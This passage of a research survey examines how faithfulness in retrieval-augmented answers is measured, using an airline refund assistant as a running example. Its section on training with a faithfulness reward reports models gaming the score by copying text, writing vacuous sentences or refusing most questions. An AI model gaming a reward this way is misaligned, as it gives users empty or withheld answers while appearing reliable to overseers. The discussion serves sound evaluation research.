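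Accurate quotation did not reliably lead to more correct answers. Averaged over the four main tests, the share of quotations that exactly matched the expected answer rose from 24.1% to 28.4% with the Mistral model, but hardly changed with Qwen3 (32.8% and 32.6%). On the multiple-choice questions, practically all of Qwen3's quotations under CHyD were verbatim, but only 51.4% exactly matched the correct answer, since the model can still copy a wrong option word for word.

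Models using CHyD can also quote when they should refuse. About a quarter of the aerospace questions had no answer in the passage, and the prompt told the models to reply "No answer" in those cases. The published accuracy figures imply that, given one passage, the models using CHyD still answered roughly 43% to 70% of these questions. SEMQA did about as badly, so the constraint neither caused the problem nor reduced it. A model could easily make the same mistake when the passenger asks where her refund will go.

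### What an exact quotation guarantees

An exact match guarantees only that the quoted words appear, in that order, in the system's copy of the source. The quotation can begin or end anywhere, so it can leave out words that change the meaning. "Refunds are paid within two weeks" would pass an exact check against the refund page if the check ignored capitalization, but it is a hallucination because it omits the preceding word, "most". CHyD would also allow it.

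Quoting whole sentences prevents this error, and Yeung goes further by always quoting whole passages. Selecting text by line number is less safe. The lines in Ive and colleagues' shortest guidelines averaged about ten words, so a sentence may run over two lines and the model may select only one.

A sentence quoted in full can still mislead out of context. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) identifies several ways this happens in summaries made entirely of sentences copied from the source. A summary may include a pronoun without the noun it refers to, or a sentence without another that it depends on. Suppose the airline added "They are valid for two years" after its sentence about vouchers. If the assistant quoted the added sentence after one about refund requests, the passenger might think she had two years to ask for her money.

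An exact match also doesn't show that the quotation is relevant. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, applied KR Labs' system to more than 114,000 research papers on language technology. They marked the useful words in 100 retrieved passages by hand, for 20 search queries, and compared several models' selections with those marks. KR Labs' small trained model did best. The researchers had marked 65.4% of the words it selected, and it found 45.4% of all the words they had marked. Part of the difference between the model's selections and the researchers' marks is disagreement over which words are useful, since Recski and colleagues describe the marking as difficult and subjective. The figures are also rough because they come from only 20 queries.

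The researchers judged 53 of the 100 passages irrelevant, so the right response to those was to quote nothing. The small model quoted nothing from 60 passages, while a Mistral model prompted to quote at greater length quoted nothing from only 35. One query asked for the number of training examples after downsampling, which means discarding some of the data. Four of the models quoted from a retrieved passage that gave detailed statistics about a dataset but did not mention downsampling.

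Some systems give the model no way to decline. Under Ive and colleagues' prompts, the model must choose the closest guideline even if none fits well, then list as many relevant lines as it can. With a similar prompt, the airline's model would produce some sentence about refunds whenever a passenger asked where the money goes.

Quoted answers can also be incomplete, which may be the more serious problem in medicine. Ive and colleagues had three clinicians rate quoted answers to 96 questions about acute care. With line numbers, the answers had no major omissions, and 8.3% had minor ones. When the prompt asked instead for the smallest safe set of sentences, 16.7% had major omissions. One of these answers, on pericarditis (inflammation around the heart), gave the main treatment but left out the accompanying drug to protect the stomach and the cardiology follow-up.

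The line-number method avoided major omissions partly by quoting more. Its prompt instructed the model to include any line it was unsure about, and its answers averaged 109 words, compared with 39 for the reference answers. On much longer national guidelines, GPT-5 mini selected 441 words on average, compared with 28 for the reference answers. A doctor in a hurry might miss the important line in an answer that long.

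Finally, an exact quotation from an outdated page is still outdated. Yeung mentions a related problem. If a collection holds two revisions of a document with the same title and section number, a lookup by reference could return the older text.

### Choppy answers and linking text

In *Show HN*, a post announcing its quotation-based system to programmers, KR Labs warns that answers can be choppy and that the system doesn't summarise or combine documents.

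Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, measured this trade-off with human readers and 480 questions. GPT-4 first wrote answers made mostly of quotations, then rewrote them more and more freely. Every version started from the same quotations, so differences in search results couldn't explain the findings. Readers rated the freer versions as more fluent and more useful, but took longer to check them. Just paraphrasing the quotations added over 40% to the time needed to verify a sentence, because readers only have to check that a quotation isn't out of context, but also have to compare a paraphrase with the original wording.

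The loss of usefulness was clearest when an answer required reasoning. One question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer contained four accurate quotations identifying one director as Argentine and the other as British, but unlike the freer version, it did not include the conclusion, "no". The airline would have the same problem if a passenger asked about a refund for a six-hour delay. The assistant could quote both pages needed to answer her question, but the passenger would have to draw the conclusion herself.

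Supporters of quotation have two replies. First, readers with a lot at stake may accept a less convenient answer if they can see the source. In a survey of 200 people by Worledge and colleagues, respondents preferred search engines to language models without citations for high-stakes questions. Second, a model can write the linking text while the facts stay in quotations. Yeung's system shows quotations on a blue background and the model's own words on white, so readers can see which parts come straight from the source. In a preliminary test with 60 questions, the hallucination rate was 2% in the white text, compared with 12% in the answers of an ordinary RAG system.

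The linking text is still the weak point of these mixed designs. Willison (2024), a programmer who commented on Yeung's article, considered the method a useful improvement but noted that the model may still choose misleading quotations or add invented details around them. Even a short heading can introduce an error. In one answer from Kovács and colleagues' system, the model wrote "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:" and the software inserted three sentences word for word from the patient's notes. The first two described the emergency operation on a ruptured artery. The third reported that the wound was healing well, which can't be a reason for the surgery, so placing it under that heading made it a false explanation. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that templates written by a model can introduce such errors and recommend checking them.

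A fixed heading is safer if it makes no claim of its own. "Our refund page says:" is true of any sentence quoted from that page. But if the software put "Where we pay your refund:" above "Most refunds are paid within two weeks", the passenger would get a confusing answer, even though every word was approved and the quotation was exact.

KR Labs also suggests using quotations for factual questions and ordinary RAG for questions that require analysis or synthesis. This gives up the guarantee for the questions where a model has the most opportunity to make mistakes. The system must also classify each question first, and it can get that wrong. For the six-hour delay, the airline might do better to show both quotations and add an approved sentence explaining that such a delay qualifies for a refund.

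Approved answers, however, have to be maintained. If the airline starts paying refunds as travel credit and updates its page, a quoting system will show the new rule once it has processed the page. An approved answer about card refunds will stay wrong until someone edits it. The airline can reduce this risk by recording which passage or internal rule each answer depends on and having software withdraw the answer when that text changes. Staff would still have to review the withdrawn answer, so approved answers make most sense for a few common questions where a mistake would be expensive. Where a refund goes is probably one of those questions, and adding the answer to the refund page would let the assistant quote it.

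## Does a higher faithfulness score mean a better-grounded answer?

Two research teams had a model answer questions without retrieving anything, then scored the answers for faithfulness. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) reports a mean score of 0.978 on 250 biomedical questions. *Capturing Design Intent Before The Code* (Krijgsman, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and Maathuis, 2026) reports a score of 0.007 on 84 questions about engineering standards.

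The gap comes from the scoring rules. Bal and Puhan used DeepEval, which by default fails a claim only if the text contradicts it, so almost all claims pass when there is no text. Krijgsman and colleagues used Ragas, which passes a claim only if the text supports it, so almost all claims fail when there is no text.

| | Biomedical (DeepEval) | Engineering standards (Ragas) |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness without retrieval | 0.978 | 0.007 |
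| Faithfulness with retrieval | 0.893–0.902 | 0.974–0.979 |
| Relevancy without retrieval | 0.287 | 0.780 |
| Relevancy with retrieval | 0.658–0.701 | 0.731–0.754 |

Bal and Puhan rightly dismiss the 0.978 as an artefact. Taken literally, the biomedical scores would mean that retrieval made answers less faithful. The Ragas result looks more sensible but needs the same caution, because any answer scored against an empty context should get about 0, even one that matches the standards in every detail. Krijgsman and colleagues nonetheless call the jump from 0.007 to 0.974 their strongest evidence that retrieval makes a real difference. A fairer baseline would score the unaided answers against the passages that the search returned for the same questions. That would show how much of the supported text the model could have written without retrieval.

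Krijgsman and colleagues also ran their complete design tool without retrieval, and its output was not measurably worse. Later documents covered 58.0% of the requirements without retrieval and 54.3% with it, as measured by text similarity. Retrieval may still help, because they did only five to ten runs per setting, all on one project, and the results varied widely. But a faithfulness score of 0.974 did not show whether retrieval improved the output.

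### Saying less

The airline could raise the refund answer's score from 0.50 to 1.00 by cutting it to "You can request a refund within 90 days." Removing the sentence about the original card improves the answer, but removing the payment time makes it worse, because the page has useful information about that for the passenger. The score would rise by the same amount if the model had kept the payment time and restored the word "most", because it doesn't account for what the answer leaves out.

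Length can also distort comparisons between systems, because a model may state its best-supported facts first and rely on its training for later ones. Suppose the passages support 95% of a model's first two claims and 60% of the next four. An answer that stops after two claims would score 0.95 on average, while one with all six would score (2 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.60) / 6, or about 0.72, even though the first two claims are equally well grounded in both. The shorter answer exposes its reader to fewer unsupported claims, but its higher score isn't evidence that the model follows its sources more closely.

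*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) reports a score of 0.739 for one complete RAG pipeline and 0.911 for another. But each pipeline used its own answer prompt, so part of the gap could come from the length and style of the answers.

### What happens when a model trains on the score

These distortions grow when a developer optimises for the score. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) used faithfulness as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. A checker, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, classified each sentence of an answer as supported by the passages or not, and the reward was the share classified as supported.

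They suspected that copying would pay. They counted a sentence as copied if at least half its words lay in runs of five or more words taken verbatim from the passages, and as authored otherwise. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, and *s*<sub>c</sub> and *s*<sub>a</sub> are the shares of copied and authored sentences that pass, the reward is

*R* = *s*<sub>a</sub> + ρ(*s*<sub>c</sub> − *s*<sub>a</sub>)

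On ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers, the checker passed 95.8% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B copied and 84.7% of those it wrote itself. At those rates, increasing the copied share from 20% to 80% would raise the reward from about 0.87 to 0.94 without making the sentences the model wrote itself any more reliable.

Pham and colleagues trained the model with GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each question (here eight) and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. They also tried two common safeguards: a "KL" penalty for drifting away from the original model, and a penalty for copying. A fourth version used DPO, which learns from pairs of answers and prefers the better-supported one. The results on ASQA, in percent except for length, were:

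| Training | Reward | Correct answers included | Words per answer | Refusals | Copied words | Empty sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 6.1 | 38.8 | 21.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 0.0 | 72.8 | 18.1 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 14.7 | 39.2 | 28.5 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 64.5 | 11.8 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 1.7 | 53.4 | 16.9 |

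"Empty" sentences are supported sentences that the model wrote itself and that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. "Correct answers included" is the share of known short answers that appear in the model's text.

Every version scored higher than the original model and included fewer correct answers. Plain GRPO produced short, mostly copied answers, 81% of which contained no sentence the model had written itself. The copy penalty stopped the copying, but the model then declined nearly two-thirds of the questions. Under plain GRPO, Llama 3.1 8B's most frequent sentences became "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its responses earned a reward of 99.8% but included only 0.5% of the correct answers. An airline assistant could score equally well by saying "The airline has rules about refunds" without stating the rules.

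Developers can encounter this problem even without training a model. When Pham and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of eight answers from the original models, the share of copied words rose for every model and question set.

Copying does seem to help faithfulness. In RAGTruth's hand-marked responses, 1.9% of copied sentences contained an error, compared with 12.2% of authored ones. Pham and colleagues accept that an ordinary faithfulness reward suits applications that need verbatim text. But the trained model was poor at quoting, since it left out many of the correct answers and didn't mark its copied words as quotations. Its score also didn't show how reliable it would be when explaining or combining passages in its own words.

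### Paying only for what the model writes itself

Pham and colleagues' remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), gives a sentence nothing if it is copied or if the question alone supports it. Any other sentence earns credit according to *p*, the checker's probability that the passages support it:

*r* = max(0, 1 − ln *p* / ln 0.5)

The credit is 0 up to *p* = 0.5, then rises to about 0.49 at 0.7, 0.85 at 0.9 and 1 at *p* = 1. A sentence with *p* near 1 therefore gets much more credit than one that barely passes.

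ASC also changes what the training compares. Plain GRPO gives every sentence the standing of its whole answer, so a copied sentence in a high-scoring answer becomes more likely along with its neighbours. Among the sentences whose likelihood GRPO would have changed in the original models' answers, it would have raised 72.0% of the copied ones and 75.5% of the well-grounded authored ones, so it barely distinguished them. ASC instead compares each sentence with all the sentences in the eight answers:

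*a* = (*r* − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the credits, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If any sentence in the group earns credit, every copied, empty or unsupported sentence gets a negative value, so training makes those sentences less likely.

For the refund page, "The airline usually pays refunds within two weeks" could receive nearly full credit, while "It will be paid within two weeks" should receive none if the checker detects that "most" is missing. An exact copy of the airline's sentence would also receive none, so ASC is the wrong way to train a system that is meant to quote.

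Pham and colleagues tested four models on five question sets, three of which they had kept out of training. In the median case, ASC cut the share of authored sentences that were unsupported by 38% and raised the number of supported authored sentences per answer by 46%. The other methods cut that share by 31% to 36%, but nearly always by copying more, writing less, adding empty sentences or refusing more often.

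The averages over all 20 combinations of model and question set show that the reward tracked quality only loosely. Gemma 4 31B, acting as judge, compared each trained model's answers with the original model's, and a tie counted as half a win. Coverage, measured on the three question sets with reference answers, is the share of a reference answer's key points that the model's answer conveyed.

| Training | Reward | Win rate against original | Coverage |
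|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | – | 45.0% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.7% | 43.6% | 42.0% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 90.2% | 34.8% | 31.4% |
| Reward for each supported sentence | 92.2% | 49.5% | 45.1% |
| ASC | 90.6% | 51.0% | 46.8% |

The method with the highest faithfulness reward produced worse answers than the original model, and the method with the best answers ranked third on reward. ASC's answers had fewer errors and more supported sentences than the original model's, but only tied with them when the judge compared the two.

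Human annotators confirmed the lower error rate. They checked one authored sentence from each model for 250 questions and found that 24.8% of ASC's were unsupported, compared with 33.2% of the original model's. The automatic rates for the same model and question set were lower, at 17.4% and 27.9%, because the automatic judge counted only near-certain errors. The relative improvement is therefore more trustworthy than the absolute rates. All the models had 9 billion parameters or fewer, and each rival method was trained only once.

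ASC rewards grounded sentences but never rewards declining to answer, so the trained models answered most of the questions that the original models had rightly refused. In 181 such cases, ASC's win rate was only 32.3%. This weakness would matter to the airline, because a model trained this way would probably be more willing to guess where a refund goes.

A different formula can reward overlong answers instead. *CTRL-RAG* (2026) trains a model with a reward calculated from the likelihood of its answers. When *LODESTAR* (2026) repeated the training, the reward kept rising as the answers grew to the maximum permitted length, and by step 300 none of them exactly matched the expected answer. *LODESTAR* treats this as a change in the form of the answers, not their content, because a GPT-4o judge still accepted 58% of them. But the judge had accepted 67% to 69% earlier in training, so the content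 probably got worse too.

### Citations added after the answer

The assistant would get the same score whether it wrote "within 90 days" because it read the refund page or because it remembered a common rule that the page happened to match. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes two properties of a citation. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped to cause the statement.

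In their example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany writes the answer first, then looks for a document to cite. It may pick one that states this fact, which makes the citation correct but unfaithful, or one that only praises Berlin's nightlife and doesn't support the answer. They call this post-rationalization and report that it affected up to 57% of citations in their experiment.

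Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model first answered a question from five passages and ended each sentence with one citation. The researchers then copied four consecutive words from one of its sentences into a passage that the sentence hadn't cited, changed nothing else, and ran the model again. If the citation moved to the altered passage, those four words must have caused the move.

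When the model was asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, it named Heath Ledger and cited an article about the actor. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still in its prompt. Citations changed in this way for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of questions about Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on questions from RAGTruth.

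As a control, Khan and Bhuyan also measured how often the model cited the same passage with nothing planted in it. In one version, they planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, and between 79% and 90% of the new answers cited it. The control rate was 100%, because they had chosen passages the model already cited, so the high rate after planting is not evidence of post-rationalization. Wallat and colleagues had no such control, so their 57% is hard to interpret.

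Even the controlled rates don't directly measure how often a model ignores its sources. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the article and then mislabelled the sentence. A citation that doesn't change may also have been attached afterwards. The experiment shows that a few matching words can determine a citation, so citations are weak evidence of where an answer came from.

Rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to fix this. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. Two had rates close to the original model's on most question sets, and the third did slightly worse. The test could have missed differences of less than about seven points, and the agents worked from fixed passages instead of searching. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found a similar gap in how agents reason. One agent's answers were competitive,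 but it scored below two rivals on almost every measure of faithfulness.

If the page supports the answer, the passenger isn't misled today, even if the assistant answered from memory. But if the airline changed the limit to 60 days, that assistant would still say 90, while one that used the page would give the new limit. Wallat and colleagues worry more about law and medicine, where sources are hard to check and a citation can lead people to trust an answer more than they should.

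The most direct test is to change the passage and see whether the answer changes, as Ju and colleagues did by swapping names. *CTRL-RAG* uses a cruder measure, accuracy with the documents minus accuracy without them. That difference rose by 6% during its training, but it would be small for any model that could answer most of the questions without the documents, even if it relied on them when they were provided. Krijgsman and colleagues point to another method, MIRAGE, which uses a model's internal values to find the passages that affected each part of its answer. Because it needs those values, MIRAGE, like SynCheck, is hard to use with hosted models.

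### Faithful to a bad source

A faithfulness score measures only whether the retrieved text supports the answer, so "Vouchers cannot be refunded" would score 1 even if the page supporting it was out of date. Wallat and colleagues note that a wrong answer can have a correct citation when the cited document is false. In a test by Fadeeva and colleagues, where half the passages had false facts inserted, the faithfulness score identified wrong answers no better than chance.

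When sources disagree, two contradictory answers may both pass as faithful. Suppose the search returns the old voucher page, which rules out refunds, and a new one that allows them. A detector that compares each claim with every passage and keeps the best result would find support for both "Vouchers cannot be refunded" and "Vouchers can be refunded". A rule that fails any contradicted claim would reject both. Neither rule identifies which page is current, because that requires information such as a date.

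One-sided evidence is harder to notice because everything in the answer can be true. If a passenger asks whether the airline's travel insurance is worth buying, the search may return only the sales page, which would fully support an answer that lists the benefits. The exclusions might be on another page of the same site, so even a balanced collection can lead to a one-sided answer.

Levy and colleagues' results suggest that faithfulness scores are a poor guide to retrieval quality. Across their matched configurations, the correlation between retrieval quality and faithfulness was −0.01, and about 5% combined high faithfulness with poor retrieval. When they expanded the collection from about 5,000 documents to 200,000, one pipeline found the right documents less and less reliably, but its faithfulness didn't fall. They suggest that other documents contained enough overlapping material to support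 an answer. Relying on those documents may be harmless when the answer is a well-known fact, but not when an airline has several versions of the same rule.

Training a model to follow its documents more closely would make it less likely to invent where the refund goes, but presumably also more likely to repeat the outdated voucher rule, even when it had learned the correct rule elsewhere.

### Which faults other measures can catch

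Defenders of faithfulness scores reply that nobody should read them alone. Bal and Puhan conclude that faithfulness "must be read alongside answer relevancy", and Ragas also measures relevance and retrieval. A developer who has reference answers can also score completeness and correctness. This is a good reply to some of the criticisms above.

It deals best with empty and evasive answers. Relevancy exposed the unaided biomedical answers, which scored only 0.287. Their prompt may have helped, because it told the model to say "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" when the documents fell short, and any such replies would have lowered relevancy. In the engineering study, relevancy was slightly higher without retrieval (0.780) than with it (0.754 at best). Ragas has a judge write questions that the answer would fit and measures how similar they are to the user's question, so a fluent guess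 on the right subject does well. "Refunds go to your original card" would get a high score. The retrieval measures were more useful there. Context recall, the share of a reference answer's claims that the retrieved text contains, was 0.133 without retrieval and 0.744 with Krijgsman and colleagues' main search method. (It should have been 0 without any text, so the judge apparently made some errors.)

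Measuring completeness reveals which answers score well by leaving things out. In Pham and colleagues' tests, coverage fell from 45.0% to 31.4% under the copy penalty. With the reward for each supported sentence, coverage was almost unchanged at 45.1%, but those models copied more than the originals in every setting. A copied sentence can be relevant, complete and correct, so a developer who objects to copying has to measure it separately.

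Checking correctness catches false and outdated sources, provided that the reference answers don't come from the same sources. If staff wrote the airline's test answers from the old voucher page, the assistant would pass on both faithfulness and correctness. Detecting one-sided answers requires reference answers that include the missing side. Detecting a citation added afterwards requires an experiment on the documents, because the answer and its source may both be fine and none of these measures would reveal the problem.

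The measures also have to stay separate. Bal and Puhan average four of them into a composite score. The unaided answers got 0.316, and more than three-quarters of that came from the meaningless score of 0.978. Setting a minimum for each measure would prevent a high faithfulness score from making up for an answer that ignores the question.

The airline can check completeness and correctness only on questions that its staff have already answered. For a new question, the assistant must use the other measures, chiefly faithfulness and relevance, to decide whether to show the passenger its reply.

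## Do the scores agree with human readers closely enough to block answers?

Most published tests of faithfulness scorers compare systems by their average scores over hundreds of answers. This is easier than deciding whether to show a passenger a particular reply, because a scorer can misjudge many individual answers and still rank the systems correctly.

### Ranking systems and stopping answers

Suppose a detector catches a share *r* of unfaithful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of faithful ones. If a share π of a system's answers is unfaithful, the detector flags a share

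*m* = π*r* + (1 − π)*f*

With *r* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, the scorer flags 13.5% of the answers from a system that is unfaithful 5% of the time, and 17% from one that is unfaithful 10% of the time. Both figures are much higher than the true rates, but the better system still ranks first. A developer who knows *r* and *f* can recover the true rate π from the flagged rate *m*, using π = (*m* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*). For the first system, this gives (0.135 − 0.1)/0.7 = 5%.

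As on Vectara's leaderboard, the ranking holds only if the detector's error rates are similar for both systems. If the better system's writing style raised the detector's false alarm rate from 10% to 15%, the detector would flag 18.25% of that system's answers, and the system would rank below the worse one.

An appendix to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* shows that judges can roughly agree on how models rank but differ widely on how many answers are hallucinated. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick each judged 511 answers from each of the three models. Of the answers by o3-mini-high, Gemini counted 29 as hallucinated (5.7%), o3-mini-high itself counted 64 (12.5%), and Llama counted 94 (18.4%), so the judges would have stopped very different numbers of answers if used to block them. All three ranked Llama last and disagreed only about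 which of the other two came first.

### How people produce the labels

Measuring *r* and *f* requires people to decide which answers are unfaithful. For RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues gave six models the same 2,965 inputs and collected 17,790 answers. The models answered everyday questions using three retrieved passages per question, summarized news articles, and described restaurants and bars using structured data from Yelp. Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field independently marked the unsupported words in each answer, and a third review followed when their markings differed considerably.

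The human readers agreed 91.8% of the time when judging whole answers and 78.8% of the time when marking the exact words at fault. Two readers could both reject the refund answer but mark different parts of "It will be paid within two weeks".

Hallucinations appeared in 29.1% of answers to questions and 68.6% of restaurant descriptions. The restaurant figure is partly due to a labelling convention. When a data field was blank and the model wrote that the restaurant lacked that feature, the annotators counted it as a hallucination.

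Because the original annotators missed so much, Yu and colleagues also relabelled 2,675 answers from RAGTruth's test set, covering all three tasks. A language model flagged 1,546 answers where its verdict differed from the original label, and two of the researchers reviewed those. The relabelling produced 1.68 times as many hallucination cases. The new labels are probably more complete, but the researchers reread only the answers a model had flagged, and they were developing their own detector, so the labels could favour detectors similar to either one.

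Long documents make labelling harder still. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, built a test set called TRIVIA+ with source texts of up to 94,000 characters. After two rounds of training, their 18 annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. The researchers therefore collected up to six labels per sentence and used the majority label. If an airline asked one employee to label its test answers, many of the labels it used to judge its detector would probably be wrong.

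Subject experts notice errors that other readers would miss, but their ratings can be hard to interpret. In *AquiLLM* (Boscoe, Saikrishnan and colleagues, 2026), five astronomers put ten questions to a system built on their own group's documents and rated 141 answers for faithfulness from 1 to 5. They caught an answer that reported a 2.4-fold difference between two models where the source supported 1.2-fold. However, the rating form did not define the five points, and each answer was rated only by the astronomer whose session produced it. On two comparison questions, fewer than half the ratings were within one point of the question's mean. With only one rater per answer, we can't tell whether this spread came from differences between the answers or between the raters.

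### Hard cases and annotated examples

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collects summaries on which hallucination detectors disagree, because detectors already handle obvious errors fairly well. The researchers ran five detectors on summaries from Vectara's leaderboard and chose the articles that produced the most disagreement. Eleven annotators, about half of whom had published research on hallucination, then labeled ten models' summaries of 66 articles.

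Even these annotators sometimes agreed no better than chance when working alone. After discussion, their agreement on summaries that were clearly faithful or clearly bad reached 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, but it was 0.58 when they also had to separate out "questionable" cases. They labelled a hallucination "benign" if common sense or general knowledge supported it but the source didn't. "Refunds go to your original card" would probably count as benign in FaithBench, but the airline would want to block it.

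Bao and colleagues scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries flagged and the share of faithful ones passed. Random guessing would score 50%. GPT-4-Turbo did best at 57.7%, and Vectara's open detector scored 51.4%. These figures are a poor guide to how the detectors perform on ordinary answers, because the researchers chose difficult cases and used some of the same detectors to find them.

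The leaderboard's ranking of the ten models nevertheless resembled the human one. The first three places were identical when only clear, unwanted hallucinations counted, and the rank correlation works out at 0.90, where 1 means the same order. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* later found less agreement. It counted every kind of hallucination in a version of FaithBench with 75 articles, and the leaderboard reversed the human order for 16 of the 45 pairs of models, compared with about 22 for a random order. Averages over many answers are easier to trust than single verdicts, but they also need checking against human judgments.

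The same paper introduced FaithJudge at the EMNLP conference in November 2025. Before the judge checks a summary, FaithJudge gives it nine other models' summaries of the same article, with the hallucinations that people marked in them. FaithJudge reversed only six of the 45 pairs. Using o3-mini-high as the judge, it reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on FaithBench's clear cases, compared with 68.8% for the best ordinary prompt. On RAGTruth's questions, the gain was smaller, from 81.6% to 85.4%.

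FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and 27 of the 203 faithful ones. It passed 50 of the 84 benign cases as faithful, so the sentence about the original card might well pass too. FaithJudge also needs annotated answers based on the same source, which a live system usually doesn't have, unlike a leaderboard with fixed articles. The airline could annotate a set of answers for its refund page and a few other busy pages, but not for every combination of passages a search might return.

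### Newer results on the same data

Some recent detectors have good reported scores but would be less suitable for blocking answers. Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini, the judge in their method, with the stronger GLM-4.7. On the 408 rechecked answers, recall rose from 0.718 to 0.983 and precision fell only from 0.845 to 0.808. On the larger relabelled set, recall was 0.992 and precision 0.663. The relabelling seems to have raised the share of unfaithful answers in that set to about 59%. If so, a precision of 0.663 means GLM-4.7 flagged roughly 70% of the faithful answers, compared with about 37% for GPT-4o mini.

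Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues tested several methods on RAGTruth's questions, using the original labels. A judge based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a precision of 0.482 and a recall of 0.856. A small Mistral model that they trained on labelled answers had a precision of 0.644 and a recall of 0.700. Some of the apparent false alarms were probably real errors that the original annotators missed.

The trained model's F1 was 0.671 on these answers. F1 combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. On HaluEval, a test set where a model had written wrong answers on request, the trained model's F1 was 0.996. A detector's advertised accuracy may therefore be misleading if it was measured on such errors. The trained model's F1 on TRIVIA+ also dropped with length, from 0.725 for texts under 1,000 characters to 0.504 for those over 5,000. The judge's dropped from 0.712 to 0.621.

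*Grounding Probes* (October 2026) tests a detector in which a separate model reads the documents and the answer, and a simple classifier uses that model's internal values to estimate whether the answer is faithful. Given one hallucinated and one faithful answer from RAGTruth, the detector scored the faithful one higher 88% to 89% of the time. With a threshold of 0.5, its F1 was 0.763 on the full test set, where 34.9% of answers contained a hallucination. For two models that hallucinated in only about 10% of their answers, the F1 fell to about 0.40.

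### What percentage agreement hides

Developers often justify a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026, and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where people had said which of two replies they preferred, the judges matched the human choice 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas, which correct for agreement expected by chance, were only 0.38 to 0.51.

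Chance agreement, which is Norman and colleagues' explanation for the gap, can't account for all of it. MT-Bench has three possible verdicts, including a tie. If chance agreement were one third, as they suggest, 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. The percentage leaves out pairs that people called a tie, so picking a winner in those pairs doesn't lower a judge's percentage.

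The judges' ranking also depended on the test. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where judges must pick the objectively correct answer. MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. The kappas on MT-Bench were so close that small differences moved a judge several places, whereas those on JudgeBench ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. None of the study's three tests, which also included RewardBench, measures faithfulness to documents, so a good result on any of them is weak grounds for choosing a faithfulness judge.

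A judge that repeats its verdicts isn't necessarily accurate either. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability in the study, 0.992, but it favored the same position in the prompt in about 69% of its comparisons, even though every pair appeared in both orders. A judge that checks one claim at a time could approve the original-card claim just as consistently.

Even kappa is hard to use when deciding whether a judge should block answers. Suppose a judge and a careful reader each flag 50 of the airline's 1,000 answers but have only 25 in common. They agree on 95% of the answers and kappa is about 0.47, yet the judge has missed half the errors the reader found. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for its unbalanced data because kappa can fall sharply when one verdict dominates. A review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), cites a study with 80% agreement and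 a kappa of 0.59. It is more useful to report separately how many unfaithful answers the judge catches and how many faithful ones it flags.

Results can also look too good when a language model marks another model's work, or its own. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues tested a judge against labels from a prompted language model and got an F1 of 0.929, but the F1 fell to 0.692 against human labels for the same answers. Models that make the same mistakes can agree with each other and still be wrong. The risk is greatest when the same model writes and judges an answer, since whatever led it to add an unsupported claim could also lead it to accept that claim.

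Small differences in score between systems are especially doubtful. In *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (Mathur, Rittner and colleagues, 2026), training on human preferences raised the faithfulness score from 0.78 to 0.80 for a system that answers questions about AI policy. A slight change in the judge's error rate between the two versions could account for that increase.

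### A gate on 1,000 answers

Suppose 50 of the airline's next 1,000 answers are unfaithful, and a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950. It blocks 40 unfaithful answers and 95 faithful ones, so only about 30% of the answers it blocks are unfaithful. Passengers see the remaining 865 answers, 10 of which are unfaithful, so the unfaithful share falls from 5% to about 1.2%.

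The share of correct alarms is

π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

and it depends heavily on π. On FaithBench's clear cases, 92% of FaithJudge's alarms were right, but two thirds of those summaries contained hallucinations. The table applies the published error rates of three methods to the airline's 1,000 answers, with counts rounded:

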